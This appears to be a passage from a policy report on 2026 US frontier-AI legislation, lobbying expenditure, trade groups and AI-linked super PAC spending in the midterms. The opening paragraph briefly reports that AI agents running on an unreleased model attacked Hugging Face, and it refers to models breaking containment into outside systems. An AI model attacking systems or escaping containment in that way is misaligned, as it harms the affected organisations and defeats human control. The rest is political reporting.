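Cimino also cited changes made to the draft after the summer's incidents. It would let a court halt a model used only internally, and would require a report when a model broke containment and entered outside systems. These protections matter because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. But the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, already allowed the government to halt internal use and required companies to report a loss of control. Mowshowitz argued that the Hugging Face attack would have triggered nothing under the draft because it did not cause $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths. By Cimino's account, OpenAI would at least have had to report it.

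Anthropic was preparing other proposals on standards for evaluators and on ways for the government to control the industry's pace. Cimino said the company was still considering how to prevent developers from shopping for lenient evaluators, although it had proposed a solution in June.

He promised revised language on preemption but gave no date. On 5 November, Baker Botts still described a bill that would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and mentioned no new version.

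### Trahan's turn to floor preemption

On 19 November Trahan moved to floor preemption, which would set a national minimum that states could exceed. But when she introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, she had praised it for giving developers "a single, clear national standard".

Making the federal rules a floor would remove the main weakness critics saw in both bills, because states could act if those rules fell behind the technology. It would also take away much of what the industry stood to gain, since OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give up the uniform rules they had sought for years. In June, OpenAI had wanted a comprehensive federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks. Anthropic's October draft would have replaced state laws on several subjects, although Cimino's promised changes would have returned some power to the states.

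Republican support was also a difficulty, because Obernolte and several of his colleagues had presented the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws, which a floor would permit. Trahan's move did not change the text they had introduced together, which still contained the ceiling.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the FRONTIER Act awaiting action in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, and Congress then left the main negotiations until after the November midterm elections. Mowshowitz had warned in October that opponents of state regulation would use the weeks between the election and the new Congress to pass preemption, while Republicans still controlled both chambers. Supporters of federal safety rules faced the same deadline, because any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 expires and has to be reintroduced.

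## Political spending, trade groups and lobbying records, 2023 to 2026

By the time Congress returned to federal safety rules after the November 2026 elections, AI companies and their executives had spent record sums to influence who would write them. Lobbying reports, campaign-finance records and trade-group letters show conduct that the companies' public statements often leave out, but they are less useful for explaining why a company acted.

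### Federal lobbying expenditure

A company that employs federal lobbyists has to report its spending every quarter. The table gives totals in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.2 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 13.1 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 14.5 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.1 | about 5 |
| OpenAI | under 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
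| Anthropic | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Most of the figures come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration* (Minkin, 2025) gives the 2024 totals and the growth rates used to calculate the 2023 figures. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* covers 2025. The 2026 figures for Meta and Alphabet add first-quarter figures from Fortune (2026) to second-quarter figures from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The other three 2026 figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes a Financial Times report.

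Anthropic's 2025 total is from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2023 spending at $210,000, while TechCrunch reported $280,000 for 2023 and $720,000 for 2024. Counts for Google also differ. Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) put its 2024 spending at only $12.1 million, probably because Alphabet's subsidiaries file separate reports.

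OpenAI and Anthropic hardly lobbied in Washington in 2023, the year their chief executives testified to the Senate. Both spent record amounts on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta still spent more than the two combined, at $5.9 million.

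Anthropic has outspent OpenAI on lobbying since 2025, although for much of that time it asked for stricter rules than OpenAI did. So a large lobbying budget doesn't show that a company is fighting regulation or getting its way. Axios reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier (*Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). Yet in the same quarter, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

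The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, since Nvidia used a tax-law definition of lobbying and the other two used the lobbying statute's. Double counting could also contribute, because a company has to include its payments to outside lobbying firms in its own total, and those firms report the same fees as income.

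### What lobbying reports leave out

In a federal lobbying report, a company names its lobbyists, the subjects they discussed, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It doesn't have to say how much it spent on each subject or which side it took. OpenAI's report for the last quarter of 2025, filed on the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), describes its lobbying on computer issues as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". That quarter, supporters of preemption tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to the defence bill, and Trump signed his order against such laws. The entry doesn't show whether OpenAI discussed either measure or what it asked for.

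Some lobbying reports name specific bills. An early one for OpenAI, in ProPublica's database, names four. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic listed the Kids Online Safety Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which deals with export controls, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). OpenAI listed safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information, both of which it was discussing publicly that September. But a company would list the same subject whether it wanted strict oversight or weaker oversight, and Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions against inferring support or opposition from a listing.

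The reports also omit some kinds of influence. The law generally treats an employee as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time, so a chief executive can meet senators without registering. Companies that use the lobbying statute's definition also leave out spending on advertising aimed at the public.

Federal totals calculated that way don't include state lobbying, which matters because California and New York passed the binding safety laws. California requires companies to report each quarter how much they spent on lobbying and which bills they lobbied on. These reports show whether a company lobbied on SB 1047 or SB 53, but not how much it spent on that bill or whether it supported it. Companies' letters to legislators are much better evidence of their positions. Other states could require lobbyists to declare whether they support or oppose a bill, as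 Iowa and Colorado already do.

### Opposition through trade groups

A company that dislikes a bill can let its trade association oppose it publicly. The association can sign letters and testify without naming its members, and it may also sue if the bill becomes law. Minkin gives the example of NetChoice, which sued to block a California law on the design of online services for children.

This arrangement may explain why Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI stayed off the lists of SB 53's supporters and opponents while five trade groups fought the bill or demanded more amendments. Several of the groups that fought state safety bills have had frontier developers as members:

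| Trade group | Frontier developers among its members | Bills it opposed or wanted amended |
|---|---|---|
| NetChoice | Alphabet, Meta and X (now part of Musk's xAI) | RAISE Act |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Google, Meta | SB 1047, SB 53 |
| TechNet | Google, Meta, OpenAI | SB 53 |
| Business Software Alliance | Microsoft, OpenAI | SB 813, AB 1405 |

Membership in a trade group doesn't by itself show what a company thinks about a bill, because these groups also deal with taxes, trade, privacy and copyright. A company may join for help with those subjects and lose an argument within the group about AI safety. Outsiders rarely learn how a group chose its position.

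Two companies have publicly disagreed with trade groups over legislation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while the main trade groups still opposed it. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed California's two auditing bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which the Business Software Alliance opposed. None of the five companies appears to have left a trade group over a safety bill. Resigning would be a stronger signal than an endorsement, because the company would lose the group's help on all other issues.

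Google and Meta said much less in their own names during the debate over SB 53. When a company takes no position and its trade association objects to a bill, legislators can reasonably ask whether the association speaks for the company. A company that doesn't want the association's letter held against it only has to answer.

### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, provided it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour a national AI framework, started in August 2025. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the new AI committees copied the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had used a large fund to punish opponents of its preferred rules and reward allies in both parties.

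HR NEWS reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) that the network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, by the network's own count. Its affiliate Think Big supports Democrats, and another affiliate, American Mission, supports Republicans. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. The largest known donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million together, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale also contributed. The Brennan Center describes Conway as a Democratic donor and notes that Lonsdale has given to Republican groups, so the network had backing from donors to both parties.

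Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City. It spent $8 million against him, according to *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a UA.News summary of a TechCrunch report. Bores lost in June 2026.

Bores also had wealthy supporters. Sledge counted $21.3 million in spending for or against him by Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, out of $50.7 million the two spent on all primaries. If this count is compatible with TechCrunch's, Public First spent more to help Bores than Leading the Future spent to defeat him, so it is hard to say the industry's money decided the race.

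A campaign like this can influence legislators who never become targets. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the network sought to "intimidate" lawmakers into not "sticking their necks out on AI safety". She is an opponent describing its motive, but the strategy Sledge attributes to the committees' cryptocurrency model would work roughly this way. A state legislator now knows that sponsoring a safety bill might attract $8 million of hostile spending in a later election.

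### Are Brockman's donations OpenAI's position?

OpenAI is not among the network's known donors, and it has treated Brockman's political giving as personal. There is a good case for respecting that distinction, because company leaders keep their political rights and staff at one company often give to opposing causes. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to President Trump's political committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), and few people would treat that gift as a statement of OpenAI's safety policy.

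But Brockman is a co-founder and the president of OpenAI, and he told WIRED that his political donations support its mission. Throughout this period, OpenAI shared Leading the Future's main aim of a national framework in place of differing state laws. These facts make it harder to treat his donations as unconnected with the company.

The campaign against Bores conflicted with OpenAI's public statements. The company welcomed the amended RAISE Act in December 2025, and Lehane praised it again in February 2026. Meanwhile, Brockman, OpenAI's president, was one of the largest funders of a network trying to keep Bores, the law's author, out of Congress. Brockman and Lehane may simply have disagreed. Someone could also accept the amended law but oppose Bores, whose original bill was much stricter.

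The donations are good evidence of what one of OpenAI's most powerful people wanted, but weaker evidence of what the company wanted. OpenAI could have reduced the doubt by saying whether it agreed with the campaign against Bores.

In September 2026, the month OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The timing could mean he had come to agree with OpenAI's new position, but he might also have been responding to growing public hostility towards the industry.

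### Company money from Anthropic and Meta

In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift of company money to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the Public First network, which supports stricter AI rules. Sledge reports that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that none of it goes to elections. Anthropic's money can still support election spending indirectly, because if it pays for staff and advertisements about policy, the network can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

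Dario Amodei also gave the network $1 million himself. Anyone who counts Brockman's donation against OpenAI should treat Amodei's the same way, but this hardly matters for Anthropic because the company made its own preference clear. Its employees have a separate committee, AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties and can accept no more than $5,000 a year from each person, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

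The Public First network supported the sponsors of both state laws on frontier safety. Besides helping Bores, it gave $3 million to a committee backing Scott Wiener, who was also running for Congress. This spending is consistent with Anthropic's support for both laws, which cost the company little to obey.

Meta also used company money, but it concentrated on state elections. It set up several committees in 2025 and 2026, including the American Technology Excellence Project and one for California, and the New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million. Meta funded these committees itself, so the spending was clearly the company's and not an executive's private political activity. Focusing on state races made sense for a company worried about state AI laws, though Meta also had other reasons to care about state politics, such as bills on children's use of social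 media.

### The November 2026 results

The AI super PACs spent much less on the general election than on the primaries. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and automation.

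*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress. In the general election, Leading the Future and its allies spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Building the Future, a super PAC closely linked to the network, supported her, and $4.8 million of AI-linked money went into the race. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Two Republican House candidates whom American Mission had backed with more than $500,000 each also lost.

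Public First exaggerated when it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", a comment reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Dozens of Leading the Future's candidates won, mostly in safe seats. They included the Florida Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom the group had supported in his primary. Public First backed losing Republicans too. It did better with Democrats such as Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who won her March primary with more than $1.6 million in support from Public First.

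The effect of AI is also hard to separate from the national swing to the Democrats. In exit polls, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision, but a voter angry about electricity bills may have no view on audits of frontier models. Some winners campaigned on AI rules, notably Manny Rutinel in Colorado, who had supported state AI laws as a legislator.

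### Studies of the industry's influence

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) about how companies might capture regulation. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned the capture of academic research, and nine mentioned information management. The experts worried mainly that rules would be missing, weak or designed to favour some goals over others. David Sacks, by contrast, worried that Anthropic's influence would lead to too much regulation.

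The interviews help identify channels of influence that lobbying reports miss. But the researchers interviewed only 17 experts, and they recorded what these people believed, not how often companies used each method or whether it worked. For example, an expert who sees a company fund research may suspect capture when the company just wants the research.

Later work has relied more on public records. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* searched lobbying reports filed with the House of Representatives and found that the number of people lobbying on AI rose from 1,311 in 2020 (11 percent of all federal lobbyists) to 3,570 in 2025 (26 percent). The total includes anyone who worked on an AI issue at least once, so it shows how much attention AI attracted in Washington but not how many lobbyists wanted weaker safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental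 Clashes Ahead* found that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

Issue One claimed that technology companies' lobbying "paid off", citing Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. The order gave several companies something they wanted, but the timing doesn't prove that their $71 million of lobbying that year caused it. Trump and his advisers had their own reasons for opposing state rules, and the Senate rejected a moratorium on such laws the same year. A convincing study would have to estimate what officials would have done without the lobbying, perhaps by comparing similar bills that attracted very different amounts of lobbying.

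Even a study that did this would measure only influence, not motive. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action contradict Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO itself noted that companies' positions vary.

Private documents such as OpenAI's paper to EU officials and Anthropic's draft bill show more about what a company wants than spending records do. But both became public because journalists obtained them, and no disclosure law would have required either company to publish them.
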